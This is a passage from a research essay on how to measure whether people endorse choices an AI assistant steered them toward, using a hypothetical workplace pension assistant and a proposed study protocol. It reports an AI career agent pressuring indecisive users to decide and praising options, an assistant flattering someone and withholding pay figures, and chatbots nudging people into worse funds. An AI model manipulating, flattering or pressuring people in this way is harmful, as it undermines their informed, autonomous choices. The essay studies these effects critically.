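People who followed the advice also agreed more strongly that it had made them feel better, by about one point on a five-point scale. The gap was the same size in the hobby group, so it is not clear evidence of endorsement. People who are ready to make changes may both follow more advice and feel better afterwards, or some people may give favourable answers to every question.

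The trial therefore shows a high rate of self-reported compliance that lasted beyond the chat, but no matching gain in well-being. It doesn't show whether people endorsed what they did, because well-being is a poor measure of endorsement. A person who followed advice to have an honest talk with her sister might feel worse for a month and still be certain she was right to do it. Asking "Would you follow that advice again?" would have measured endorsement more directly.

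A smaller trial came closer to this. Serena Soh and colleagues had young American adults spend four days reflecting on their careers, either with a GPT-4o agent or by writing answers to nearly identical questions in an online form. Participants picked a career goal, chose an obstacle and a way around it, planned three steps, and imagined their future selves. The researchers ran the trial with 165 students and then with a larger sample, of whom 224 finished. To measure how settled participants felt, they used two identity questionnaires before the programme, after it and a month later.

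*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) reports these differences from the larger sample. A minus sign means that people who talked to the agent scored lower than people who filled in the form.

| Outcome | Standardised difference |
|---|---|
| Exploring a commitment in depth | −0.08 |
| Identifying with a commitment | −0.07 |
| Making a career commitment | −0.07 |
| Making commitments in general | −0.05 |
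| Doubt about career plans | +0.04 |
| Flexibility about careers | +0.06 |
| Sense of purpose and meaning | −0.08 |
| Exploring a range of careers, one month later | +0.13 |

Identifying with a commitment means feeling that the choice is one's own, which is close to reflective endorsement. The differences are all small, and some may not be bad, since a person who ends the week less sure that she wants to be a lawyer may have learned something useful about herself. But the programme was meant to help people explore careers and commit to one, and a form that costs almost nothing was slightly better at helping them commit.

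To find out why, Nepal and colleagues classified all 17,930 messages in the conversations. Pressure to decide predicted how people fared, but the amount of praise didn't, even though the agent praised people in about half of its messages to the larger sample. The form asked for each decision once and accepted whatever people wrote. The agent nearly always asked again when someone gave a vague answer or tried to combine two options, and 45% of its requests for a decision came with praise, often for one of the options.

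About half of the repeated requests produced a commitment, but people worded these commitments less firmly, averaging 3.82 out of 5 for firmness, about half a point below the rest. People who got more requests to decide also reported more doubt about their career plans at the end (β = 0.25, so one standard deviation more requests went with a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt). This held after adjusting for their initial doubt.

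The agent would have made more requests of indecisive people, who might have ended up doubtful anyway. The link between requests and doubt was the only one of 32 to survive correction for multiple testing. It is based on 107 people, and it was weaker and not significant among the students. Nothing in the conversations predicted how people felt a month later. Nepal and colleagues therefore call pressure the best-supported explanation, not a proven cause. An experiment could settle whether pressure is the cause by randomly limiting how often the agent may ask.

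Researchers who had looked only at the chats would have gotten the opposite impression. People tended to sound more certain at the end of a session than at the start, and they worded decisions the agent had asked for about as firmly as those they volunteered. Likewise, an employee who tells the assistant "Yes, definitely plan A" may not endorse the plan later, so researchers would still need to ask her the following week.

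### When the steer changes what people value

People know more when they judge a choice later, which is a reason to trust that judgement over their earlier one. The case for trusting it more is less clear if the assistant changed the values they judge by.

Suppose Marcus never sees the material about plan B and stays in plan A. Three years later he says tobacco no longer bothers him. Or suppose Nadia, an accountant, asks a career assistant whether to accept a promotion or retrain as a teacher. At the start she says she wants a secure income and a house near her parents. The assistant favours teaching and, over several weeks, persuades her that meaningful work matters more. Two years later she earns $20,000 less, still rents, and says she would never go back. Her approval is sincere and well informed, but the assistant helped create the values behind it.

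Sunstein gives a case where changing someone's preferences seems harmless. Jonathan enjoys talking on the phone while driving, until a series of vivid warnings puts him off. Now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. Before the warnings, he would have said they would make him worse off, but afterwards he says they made him better off. Most people would trust his later judgment.

Mary's case is harder because she has no earlier preference to appeal to, and her later preference comes from the default. If her employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, she prefers that plan and has no interest in switching, but if it enrols her in an expensive plan with generous cover, she prefers that one. Asked whether she is better off, she would say yes in both cases, as would pension choosers who would endorse either plan.

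For Mary, as for the undecided patient, Sunstein would look at direct evidence of welfare or at what informed people choose. He also admits some discomfort with approval that the designer has produced. He cites the end of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother and, by his own later judgement, is doing well.

*Transformative Experience* (2014), by the philosopher L. A. Paul, describes a deeper difficulty with experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about most. Her main example is becoming a parent. Before having a child, a person can't know what it will be like for her, so she can't assign it a value by imagining it. Afterwards she knows, but the choice has changed the priorities she judges it by, so neither her earlier nor her later judgment is neutral.

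Paul's argument is a problem for Sunstein's appeal to informed people's choices. Nadia can read about salaries and workloads, but on Paul's view she can't learn from reading what it is like to be a teacher. People who have done both jobs know more, but teaching has also changed them. Paul proposes that people can choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. Nadia could reasonably decide that she wants to find out, without claiming to know that she will be happier.

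Critics reply that people can learn from others' experience. If most former accountants with Nadia's priorities are glad they moved into teaching, that is evidence that she would be too, even if she can't imagine what doing the job is like. Such evidence helps predict her satisfaction, but it doesn't settle whether the satisfaction she would feel after changing should count in favour of changing her.

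Paul's argument applies much more to Nadia than to Marcus, because pensions rarely transform people. A more ordinary possible explanation for Marcus's change of heart is that people may come to like whatever they have chosen.

### Does choosing something make people like it more?

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products such as toasters and coffee makers. He then let them choose between two of the products and asked them to rate everything again. The women tended to rate the product they had chosen higher than before and the one they had turned down lower. Psychologists explained this as a way to reduce the discomfort of giving something up, and hundreds of experiments used the same design over the next fifty years.

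In 2010, the economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen showed that the design would produce this result even if choosing changed no one's preferences, because ratings are imprecise and a choice reveals something about preferences that the first rating missed.

Suppose 100 employees rate both pension plans 6 out of 10. Half of them would accurately rate A at 7 and B at 5, and the other half the reverse. Everyone picks the plan they prefer. When they rate the plans again, more accurately, the chosen plan averages 7 and the rejected plan 5. The gap has grown from zero to two points although nobody's feelings have changed.

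Chen and Risen had some people rate the options twice before choosing, so the choice could not have affected either rating. The ratings still moved apart in favor of the option people later chose. The proper measure of the effect of choosing is therefore how much further the ratings move apart when people choose after the first rating and before the second than when they choose after both.

Studies that correct for the problem still tend to find an effect, but a smaller one than the early research suggested. In one experiment, Tali Sharot and colleagues had people make what they thought was a choice between two hidden holiday destinations. The choice was fake, so it could not reveal a preference, yet people later rated the destination they thought they had picked more highly, though not when a computer had picked for them. A second study by Sharot's team found that choices between holidays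 still affected people's ratings about three years later. The lasting preferences in the choice-blindness experiment with faces also suggest that choices can change preferences.

So Marcus may like plan A better partly because he picked it. The pension experiment can test this by comparing everyone steered to A with everyone steered to B. A coin toss decides who is steered to which plan, so the groups don't depend on what people already preferred, as they would if we compared people who chose A with people who chose B.

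Suppose that a year later the first group rates plan A at 6.5 on average and the second rates it at 6.2. If the direction of the steer affects only the moved choosers, who are 25% of the staff, it has raised their liking for A by 0.3/0.25, or 1.2 points. Some of this may come from the assistant's arguments rather than from choosing or owning the plan. If the groups already differed by 0.2 points after the chat but before anyone had chosen, and that difference would have lasted, it accounts for 0.2/0.25, or 0.8 points, and only the other 0.4 arose later.

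An increase of this kind doesn't make later approval worthless, but it can add to the number of people who would endorse either plan.

### Whose values should decide?

One answer is to judge a steer by the values people held before it. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit land and fears that age will make him conservative. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, and asks his wife never to let him revoke it, whatever he says later. People who side with the young man think earlier values can have authority over later ones. By this standard, an employer could not justify a steer by changing what employees want. Plan A would be wrong for Marcus, and teaching would be wrong for Nadia. But the standard also counts against the warnings that stopped Jonathan from phoning while driving, and it makes anything Nadia learns in a classroom irrelevant.

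Judging by later values reverses all these verdicts. It gives weight to the views of the people who have to live with the result and know most about it, but it rewards any assistant that changes people thoroughly enough. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has also argued that being glad about a decision later doesn't show that it was right. A teenager who has a baby may come to love the child and be unable to wish it away, even though she had good reason to wait. Similarly, Nadia has grown attached to her pupils and can be right to be glad she met them, without this being a reason for an assistant to have pushed her into teaching.

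A more cautious rule would accept a choice only if the person's earlier and later values both support it. Ruth's pension passes because she wanted low costs at the start and still does. Marcus's plan fails because of the tobacco. Nadia's move fails too, but if she had stayed in accountancy and become a senior accountant, she would probably have approved of staying both at the start and later. The rule therefore favours choices that leave people as they are. In a 2024 paper on AI systems that can influence preferences, Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight formal standards for what such systems should aim for. They found that every standard either permitted influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be of much use.

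The result also depends on how broadly researchers describe a person's values. The warnings conflict with Jonathan's love of phone calls but not with his wish to stay alive. If Nadia's deepest aim was always to have a life she was proud of, perhaps both of her selves support teaching. But almost any career would fit an aim that broad, so researchers should use the values as people stated them before the chat.

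The last answer is to consider how the change came about, as Christman's account of autonomy does. This explains why Jonathan's change of mind seems acceptable and the one in Orwell's novel doesn't. Jonathan learned about a real danger, while torture broke Orwell's hero. Marcus would pass if he had read the arguments about whether avoiding tobacco shares does any good and found them unconvincing, but not if he had merely stopped thinking about it. Nadia would pass if the assistant had given her the salary figures, put her in touch with teachers who had quit, and suggested two weeks in a school before she resigned. If it had flattered her and not mentioned the pay, she would fail, however happy she is now.

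| Judge by | Marcus, who no longer minds about tobacco | Nadia, who now loves teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier values | Fails | Fails |
| Later values | Passes | Passes |
| Only what both support | Fails | Fails |
| How the change came about | Passes if arguments changed his mind, fails if he just got used to it | Passes if she knew the pay and had tried the work |

Looking at the history also raises problems. Someone has to decide which influences are legitimate, and vivid warnings like those Jonathan saw are a borderline case because they work partly by frightening people. People also have poor memories of how they changed their minds, so researchers need the transcripts. And a fair process can still lead to a bad result. If Nadia had tried teaching first, known the pay and still come to hate the job, nobody would say she endorses it.

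Earlier values are usually good enough for judging the pension choice, provided that people can revise them after seeing the facts. Few employees will change what they care about because of a fee table, and when someone like Marcus does, researchers can ask him why. For a change of career, earlier values would rule out too much and later ones too little, so researchers have to rely mostly on the history.

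Before the first conversation, a researcher could also ask Nadia which of her priorities she is willing to have an assistant challenge. She might be open to caring less about money but not want anyone to talk her out of living near her parents. If she later loves a teaching job in her home town, she has changed in a way she agreed to risk. But if the job is 500 miles away and she no longer minds, her approval deserves much more suspicion. As Paul would point out, she can't foresee all the ways teaching will change her, but she can still say what she is prepared to find out.

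## Combining the measures in one study

Researchers can collect ratings, justifications, revised choices and later reports of regret from the same employees. But answering one set of questions can change how people answer the next, so the order matters, and some employees should skip the early questions.

### A protocol for the pension assistant

1. **Values and first leanings.** Four weeks before enrolment, employees say how long they expect to stay, how much costs matter to them, and whether they mind what their savings pay for. A random half also read a neutral summary of both plans and say which they lean towards. The other half don't, because stating a view first can make people harder to steer.
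2. **Random assignment.** A computer gives each employee an assistant that favours A, one that favours B, or one that only states facts.
3. **Choice.** Employees enrol in a plan. Everyone hears the same thing about switching, which is free.
4. **Ratings.** After the chat closes, employees rate their autonomy, their satisfaction and any threat to their freedom.
5. **Unaided justification.** They explain the choice without the assistant's text, give the best case for the other plan, and respond to a changed case.
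6. **Disclosure and fresh choice.** They learn what their assistant did, read a case for each plan, choose again on a blank form, and say whether they stand by their original choice.
7. **Follow-up.** Eight weeks later, researchers ask about endorsement and regret, and whether employees would want the same assistant again. They repeat the questions after three years, when plan A has started to pay off, and include people who have left the firm.

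Half of each group skips steps 4 and 5 and goes straight from the choice to the disclosure.

The endorsement formula uses only the two steered groups. The facts-only group shows how much each steer changes choices by itself, and how well people rate and justify a pension that nobody pushed. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) used a similar design with two index funds, one of which paid more whatever the market did. Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. A chatbot promoting that fund raised the share to 87.2%, and one promoting the worse fund lowered it to 34.4%, a slightly larger effect. However, the researchers ran the no-advice and chatbot conditions on different days and randomized only which fund the chatbot promoted. The pension study should randomly assign people to all three groups at the same time.

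### Why this order

Ratings come before the fresh choice because people seem to like a choice less when they can still change it. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught students to print two of their own photographs, then let them keep one. Some could swap it within a few days and others couldn't. Students whose choice was final grew fonder of their print than those who could swap, even though only one student asked to swap. The result was similar in an experiment with art posters, where people learned only after choosing whether they could swap. Both experiments were small. In each, fewer than 30 people reported how they felt some time after choosing, and the rest only predicted their feelings. But researchers can easily avoid the problem by collecting the ratings before they mention a second choice.

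Employees also have to justify their choice before the disclosure, since the case for each plan would give them reasons they didn't have when they enrolled. But thinking about reasons can change what people choose next.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, asked 43 students to rate five posters and take one home. Beforehand, about half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies. Among students who hadn't analysed their reasons, 95% took a Monet or a Van Gogh rather than a humorous poster, compared with 64% of those who had. About 25 days later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters. Wilson and colleagues think people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, choose on that basis, and later return to their original taste.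 In the pension study, an employee who has just written about fees might give them too much weight when she chooses again.

Giving reasons can also entrench a choice. In choice-blindness experiments on political opinions, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, 2018) found that people's false beliefs about their earlier answers, and the reasons they made up for those answers, could lastingly change their attitudes. An earlier paper, *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, reported changes a week later, most clearly among people who had been free to explain themselves at length.

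Giving every group the same questions doesn't stop the questions from biasing the endorsement estimate. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) recommends identical measures in every arm of a trial, which works when researchers want the difference between two arms and the questions affect both equally. But the endorsement formula estimates a level rather than a difference, so if writing down reasons makes everyone 5 percentage points more likely to endorse their plan, the estimate for moved choosers is 5 points too high.

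This is why half the employees skip the ratings and justification. The approach follows the Solomon four-group design, which randomises whether people get the early measurements as well as whether they get the treatment. French and colleagues would reserve it for trials with several warning signs that measurement will affect the results, because such effects are often small. The pension study has one obvious warning sign, which is that writing the justification makes people reflect, and the study is about what they think on reflection.

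With 1,000 employees in each of the three groups, the difference in overall endorsement between those who skipped the early steps and those who didn't has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. For moved choosers alone, the margin is about 22 points, so the comparison would detect only a very large effect.

### How many people the study needs

In the worked example, 65% of employees take A when steered to A and 40% take A when steered to B, a difference of 25 percentage points. The shares who both take A and endorse it are 50% when steered to A and 36% when steered to B, a difference of 14 points. The estimated endorsement rate among moved choosers is therefore 14/25, or 56%. Its margin of error depends on the uncertainty in both differences.

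The *delta method* approximates the combined uncertainty. Give each employee a score of 1 for taking and endorsing A, or 0 otherwise, then subtract 0.56 if they took A. People who endorse A score 0.44, people who take it without endorsing it score −0.56, and people who take B score 0. The average score is 0.136 in both groups. The variances are:

- Steered to A: 0.50 × 0.44² + 0.15 × 0.56² − 0.136² = 0.125
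- Steered to B: 0.36 × 0.44² + 0.04 × 0.56² − 0.136² = 0.064

With 1,000 people per group, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √((0.125 + 0.064)/1,000) / 0.25 = 0.108

So the estimate is 56%, give or take 11 points. With 100 people per group, the margin is 34 points, which gives a range of 22% to 90%. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because the delta method works badly when the number it divides by could be close to zero. Here that number is the moved share, which with so few people is 25%, give or take 13 points.

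The margin is wide mostly because of the division by 0.25. If the assistant moved only 10% of employees and the variances stayed the same, 1,000 people per group would give a margin of 27 points. A study with a stronger steer needs fewer people. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot's direction changed the choices of about 53% of people. With that share and the same variances as in the pension example, 300 people per group would give a margin of about 9 points. But an employer shouldn't make its assistant pushier just for precision, because a pushier assistant would move different people, and they might feel differently about it.

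Few employers can enrol 3,000 people at once. A smaller firm could pool its results with other firms that offer the same two plans, or drop the facts-only group and put everyone in the steered groups.

### What to decide before collecting data

**The definition of endorsement.** The same study can produce several plausible endorsement rates, depending on how endorsement is defined. In the examples so far, 56% of the people the assistant moved to A said they stood by it, but only 44% kept it when they chose again. An employer who saw both results before choosing a definition would be tempted to report the 56%. Researchers could specify beforehand that an employee endorses a plan only if she picks it again on the blank form and says she stands by her original choice, with "I don't mind either way" as a separate category.

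**Exclusions.** Greubel and colleagues preregistered their group sizes and a rule excluding anyone who got a comprehension question wrong twice. They lost 498 of 4,198 people, partly because some people, only in certain conditions, got tired of waiting for a human partner. The pension study can avoid such uneven losses by applying its exclusion rules before assigning anyone an assistant.

Suppose the employer decides that favouring A is unacceptable if endorsement among moved choosers is more than 10 points lower than it would be if the employer favoured B. In the example, 80% of moved choosers would endorse B and 56% would endorse A. The same method gives a difference of 24 points, with a margin of 12 points for 1,000 people per group. The whole range, from 12 to 36 points, is over the limit, so the employer can conclude that favouring A is unacceptable. With 100 people per group, the margin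 would be 39 points, and the employer couldn't tell whether the difference was over the limit. The employer should also be able to justify choosing 10 points as the limit.

**Dropouts.** The analysis keeps everyone in the group the computer assigned them to, even if they closed the chat after one message. Enrolment records show what they chose, so only their later answers can go missing. But even a few missing answers can change the estimate a lot. Suppose 3% of the group steered to A take that plan and never say whether they endorse it. If all of them endorse A, the estimate for moved choosers is 12 points (3/0.25) higher than if none do. Researchers should report both extremes. French and colleagues warn that too many questions can make people drop out of a trial, which is another reason to keep the ratings short.

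### Reading the results together

The patterns below describe moved choosers. To find out how common a pattern is, researchers have to count the people who show every part of it, because high average ratings and frequent reversals could come from different employees. If 12% of the group steered to A take it, rate it highly and later leave it, compared with 2% of the group steered to B, then (12 − 2)/25, or 40%, of moved choosers rated A highly and later left it.

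| Pattern | Likely reading | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| High ratings, frequent reversals after disclosure | People were content because they didn't know about the steer or the other plan | How many facts-only employees also switch after being told that some assistants favoured a plan |
| Weak reasons, stable choice | Trust in the adviser, indifference or inertia | Whether they would still trust the assistant if the employer gained from A, and whether they completed the blank form |
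| Good reasons, later regret | Bad luck, changed circumstances, or a reason that mattered less than expected | Whether they would choose the same again knowing only what they knew then |
| Low autonomy ratings, stable choice | They want the plan but dislike how the assistant behaved | Whether they would choose a facts-only assistant next time |
| Endorsement after disclosure, reversal weeks later | The reflection stage may have been a second steer | Whether the result depends on which writers' arguments they read |
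| Good results on every measure, whichever plan they got | Both plans are acceptable, or people adapt to either | Whether endorsement is higher for one plan |

Averaging the measures into a single score would hide these patterns. Suppose the people whose choices were changed by one assistant score 90 out of 100 for satisfaction, 60 for their justifications and 30 for keeping the plan after disclosure, while those whose choices were changed by another score 30, 60 and 90. Both groups average 60, but the first group is happy with a plan they drop once they know the facts, while the second is annoyed by the assistant but still wants the plan. The employer should change what the first assistant recommends and how the second one interacts with people.

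An average also gives the least sensitive measure as much weight as any other. Autonomy ratings hardly change in most nudge experiments, so including them in the average would make any two assistants look more alike. It is better to choose endorsement after disclosure as the main outcome in advance and use the other measures to explain it.

### What simulated users can do

Researchers increasingly use language models to simulate users, which is much cheaper than recruiting 3,000 employees. Simulated employees are useful for rehearsing a study because they can reveal a confusing question, a form that loses answers, or an assistant that stops favouring its assigned plan. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) likewise treats simulation in product design as support for early decisions, not as a replacement for studies with people.

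Language models standing in for users are much less reliable for estimating how people will respond. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) used models to repeat an experiment in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. When the AI sounded confident about college maths, people relied on it 90% of the time, while one model relied on it 5% of the time and another 95%. In a second test, which balanced the order of the options, the most accurate model was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of the differences between subjects, such as maths and law, were off by 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 points for assuming that the subject made no difference.

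Wang and Hu tested fairly small open models. Newer ones may do better, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks and found that more capable models weren't reliably more realistic. The simulated customers were too cooperative, rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, and gave it higher ratings than people did. In the pension study, these tendencies would produce too much compliance and satisfaction.

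*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. The simulated users matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well, so relying on simulated users could hide problems that affect only some employees.

Simulated employees may also respond more strongly to nudges than real ones. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) gave leading models a decision task designed for people, and PsyPost reported the result under the headline *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*. A simulation could therefore exaggerate the moved share and make the planned sample too small. If the simulated share were 50% and the true share were 25%, the margin of error would be about twice as large as planned. A small pilot with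 real employees would give a better estimate.

Simulated users can't replace real participants in the later steps. A model can write a plausible paragraph about regretting plan A, but it hasn't paid the fees or changed jobs, and it has no savings to keep out of tobacco investments.

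## When steering improves outcomes but lowers endorsement

An employer may find that a pushier assistant gets more people into the cheaper pension plan, but fewer of them endorse the choice. Whether to use that assistant is partly a moral question. Researchers can help by measuring outcomes and endorsement separately.

Researchers need a measure of the outcome that doesn't depend on people's approval. In the pension example, they could use the employer's records to calculate the fees each employee pays over the years she actually stays. If they instead asked people whether the plan was good for them, an assistant that talked people into liking plan A would seem to have improved the outcome.

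Plan A saves Marcus money, but he would rather pay more and avoid tobacco. Researchers should therefore report that employees paid lower fees, not that they were better off.

### Three assistants compared

Suppose an employer randomly assigns each employee one of three assistants, and everyone will stay long enough for plan A to be cheaper. The first assistant only states facts. The second gives reasoned advice by recommending A, explaining why, and describing who might prefer B. The third uses the strong steer from the earlier examples, with its warm description and ticked box. After learning what their assistant did, employees say whether they endorse their plan.

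| Assistant | Choose A | Share of those who endorse it | Choose A and endorse it | Choose A without endorsing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 48% | 90% | 43% | 5% |
| Reasoned advice | 58% | 88% | 51% | 7% |
| Strong steer | 65% | 77% | 50% | 15% |

The strong steer gets the most people into the cheaper plan, but slightly more people both choose and endorse that plan after reasoned advice. This one-point lead means little, since its margin of error would be over 4 points with 1,000 people per group. The last column shows a clearer difference. For every 100 employees, the strong steer puts 7 more people in plan A than reasoned advice does, which lowers fees, but the number in A who don't endorse it rises by 8.

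Which assistant is best depends on how much a low-fee plan is worth when the employee doesn't endorse it. We can give an employee 1 point for taking A and endorsing it, and 0 for taking B. Someone who cares only about fees would also give 1 point for an unendorsed A, while someone who thinks endorsement is essential would give 0. Someone who thinks steering a person into a plan she rejects is worse than leaving her to pay higher fees would give a negative score.

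| Points for an unendorsed A | Facts only | Reasoned advice | Strong steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 58 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 55 | 58 |
| 0 | 43 | 51 | 50 |
| −0.5 | 41 | 48 | 43 |
| −1 | 38 | 44 | 35 |

These are totals per 100 employees. The facts-only assistant never has the highest total. The strong steer does unless an unendorsed choice is worth less than about an eighth of an endorsed one, so by these totals a person has to care a great deal about endorsement to reject the strong steer.

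But the count leaves out people who take plan B and are happy with it. In the earlier example, 33% of employees given the strong steer took B anyway and endorsed it, which brings the share of that group who endorsed their plan to 83%. If 90% of the people who take B after hearing only facts also endorse their choice, the facts-only total is 90%, and the strong steer looks worse than no steer.

The count also leaves out how much each person saves and whether people who object can still switch. Marcus loses an hour to the steer if he can move to B free of charge after the disclosure, but he loses far more if plan A locks him in for ten years.

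### Do results and approval diverge in practice?

Researchers found signs of a conflict between outcomes and endorsement before today's chatbots existed. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to make meals healthier. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps, but a quarter of its suggestions removed the wrong ingredient.

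Some designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others tried to make people think by having them answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the immediate designs and 48% with the others. They found the right ingredient 8% and 27% of the time, respectively, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. But the designs meant to make people think didn't improve accuracy across all the questions, so people may also have rejected some good suggestions.

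Trust in the AI averaged 3.91 out of 5 with the immediate designs and 3.72 with the designs that made people think, and people's wish to use the system often averaged 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was significant. The evidence that people disliked what helped them is mainly correlational. Those who trusted and preferred their system more did worse when the AI was wrong. But among people who enjoy effortful thinking, both ratings were significantly lower with the designs that made them think, and these people also benefited most. Buçinca and colleagues measured only liking and trust. They didn't show people which suggestions had been wrong and then ask whether they would want the delay again.

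A more recent experiment, *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), let people decide how much control to give up. In groups of three, 243 people played three bargaining games, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In one game, an AI advisor recommended each move and the player could change it. In another, a coach commented on the player's own plan. In the third, a delegate made the move and the player couldn't veto it. All three assistants used the same Google model, and players could act without them on any turn.

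| AI's role | Players who would choose it for another game | Change in the group's gains compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |

The other 21% wanted no AI. Gains are a percentage of the most a group could have made. Groups without AI, who had played in an earlier experiment, averaged 53.7%. Only the delegate's effect was significant (p = 0.033), but not after correcting for the three roles tested (p = 0.10).

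Zhu and colleagues think the advisor and coach helped less than the delegate because people changed or ignored good suggestions, but their data only partly support this. Accepted trades that began with an AI offer created about as much value with the advisor as with the delegate. The bigger difference was in the offers people made themselves, which created more value in the delegate games. The delegate may have improved trading for everyone, or the better bargainers may have chosen to play without it.

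Chips are also a narrow measure of success. When players changed the advisor's offers, they made them smaller more often than larger, and people in this game tend to propose even swaps. This earns them fewer chips, but some may have accepted that for a trade that felt fair.

The 44% is a stated preference, and the instructions deliberately left out how well the AI bargained. Had players known, some might have switched to the delegate. Others might have kept the advisor despite the worse outcomes, and that choice would have been much closer to reflective endorsement.

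Approval can also change once people see how a decision turned out. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, asked 21 people to manage an imaginary investment portfolio with two assistants, one after the other. One assistant recommended funds to buy or sell, while the other had people write their own plan and then commented on it.

Before seeing any results, 86% were confident in the decisions they had made with the recommending assistant, compared with 67% for the one that extended their reasoning. After they saw how the portfolio performed over the next two simulated years, satisfaction was 43% for the recommending assistant and 67% for the other. People also spread their money over slightly more countries with the assistant that extended their reasoning, but they took twice as long, and 11 preferred the recommending assistant while 10 preferred the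 other.

The 43% and 67% represent only 9 and 14 participants, and Reicherts and colleagues ran no significance tests. Satisfaction after seeing the results is closer to endorsement than confidence beforehand is, but it partly reflects luck, and the researchers had invented the price changes. They also asked people how each assistant had affected their decisions, but the satisfaction rating was about how those decisions turned out.

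Sometimes people get a worse result and their ratings hardly change. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The researchers ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12.

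People rated the fairness of the deals at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Their satisfaction with the deals didn't differ significantly either. These ratings didn't reflect a real disadvantage. Claude users similarly approved of conversations that could distort their beliefs.

Participants also saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four runs and ranked the results. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. That split could be chance, but the group is also too small to rule out a real preference for Opus. The ranking is the closest any of these four experiments came to reflective endorsement, because people could compare the alternatives, though they still didn't know which model had represented them.

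### What people give up to stay in control

If people value making their own decisions, they can lose something by being steered, even when it saves them money. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) tried to measure this in *The Control Premium*. Participants estimated how likely they and a partner were to answer quiz questions correctly, then chose between a prize that depended on their own answer and one that depended on their partner's.

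Participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. Based on their own estimates of their chances, they would have done so 56.4% of the time if they had wanted only to maximise their winnings. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of the expected winnings to keep control. Overconfidence can't easily explain this, because the comparison already uses participants' own estimates.

In an earlier draft with the same title, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) report that the most common premium was zero, while more than a quarter of participants would pay to keep control and a few preferred to give it up. They also note that losing money to keep control may not make people worse off. An employee who pays $100 a year more for a pension she picked without being pushed might also think the money was well spent.

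But participants in the experiment always chose the bet themselves, and they paid to have the prize depend on their own performance. The 8% to 15% figure is therefore not an estimate of what people would pay to avoid being steered.

Some people may accept an algorithm's help if they keep a little control. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites research in which people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could slightly affect the result. An assistant that let employees adjust its recommendation might therefore lower endorsement less than one that simply enrolled them.

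Arad and Rubinstein (2018) studied resistance to the nudge itself in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*. Students in Germany, Israel and the United States imagined working for a firm with a savings scheme. Some were told they could join an arrangement that would save 8% of their salary every month until they cancelled it. Others were told that the government had required employers to enrol everyone in the same arrangement, but that employees could opt out.

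| Country | Would join if offered the arrangement | Would stay if enrolled because of the government |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 74% | 42–55% |
| Israel | 79% | 68–70% |
| United States | 78% | 60–65% |

The ranges cover two versions of the survey with the questions in different orders. In every country, the default made students less likely to save. Taken at face value, the figures imply that at least 9% to 32% of students, depending on the country and version, were frame-defiers like Owen, compared with only 5% in the pension example.

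Real defaults probably provoke much less defiance. The students made imaginary choices, opting out took no effort, and the survey drew attention to the government's role. By contrast, automatic enrolment raised participation at the insurance firm that Goldin and Reck studied.

Arad and Rubinstein also measured how much effectiveness people would give up for a method they preferred. They described two policies for improving people's diets and varied how many people each would help. Among students who accepted that the government should do something, 21% to 37% preferred an app with nutritional information to a rule that menus list the healthiest dishes first, even when the app would help fewer people. Almost half of this group would accept a shortfall of 12 percentage points or more. When the alternative was background music that influences diners unconsciously, 55% to 67% preferred plain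 labels even if the labels helped fewer people.

An employer could ask staff a similar question: "Would you rather have an assistant that only gives facts and gets 48% of people into the cheaper plan, or one that pushes plan A and gets 65% into it?" Researchers could vary the percentages to learn how much weight employees give to the method, instead of picking a weight for them, but they would still need to ask Marcus about his own pension.

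### Asking what people would pay to keep or avoid a nudge

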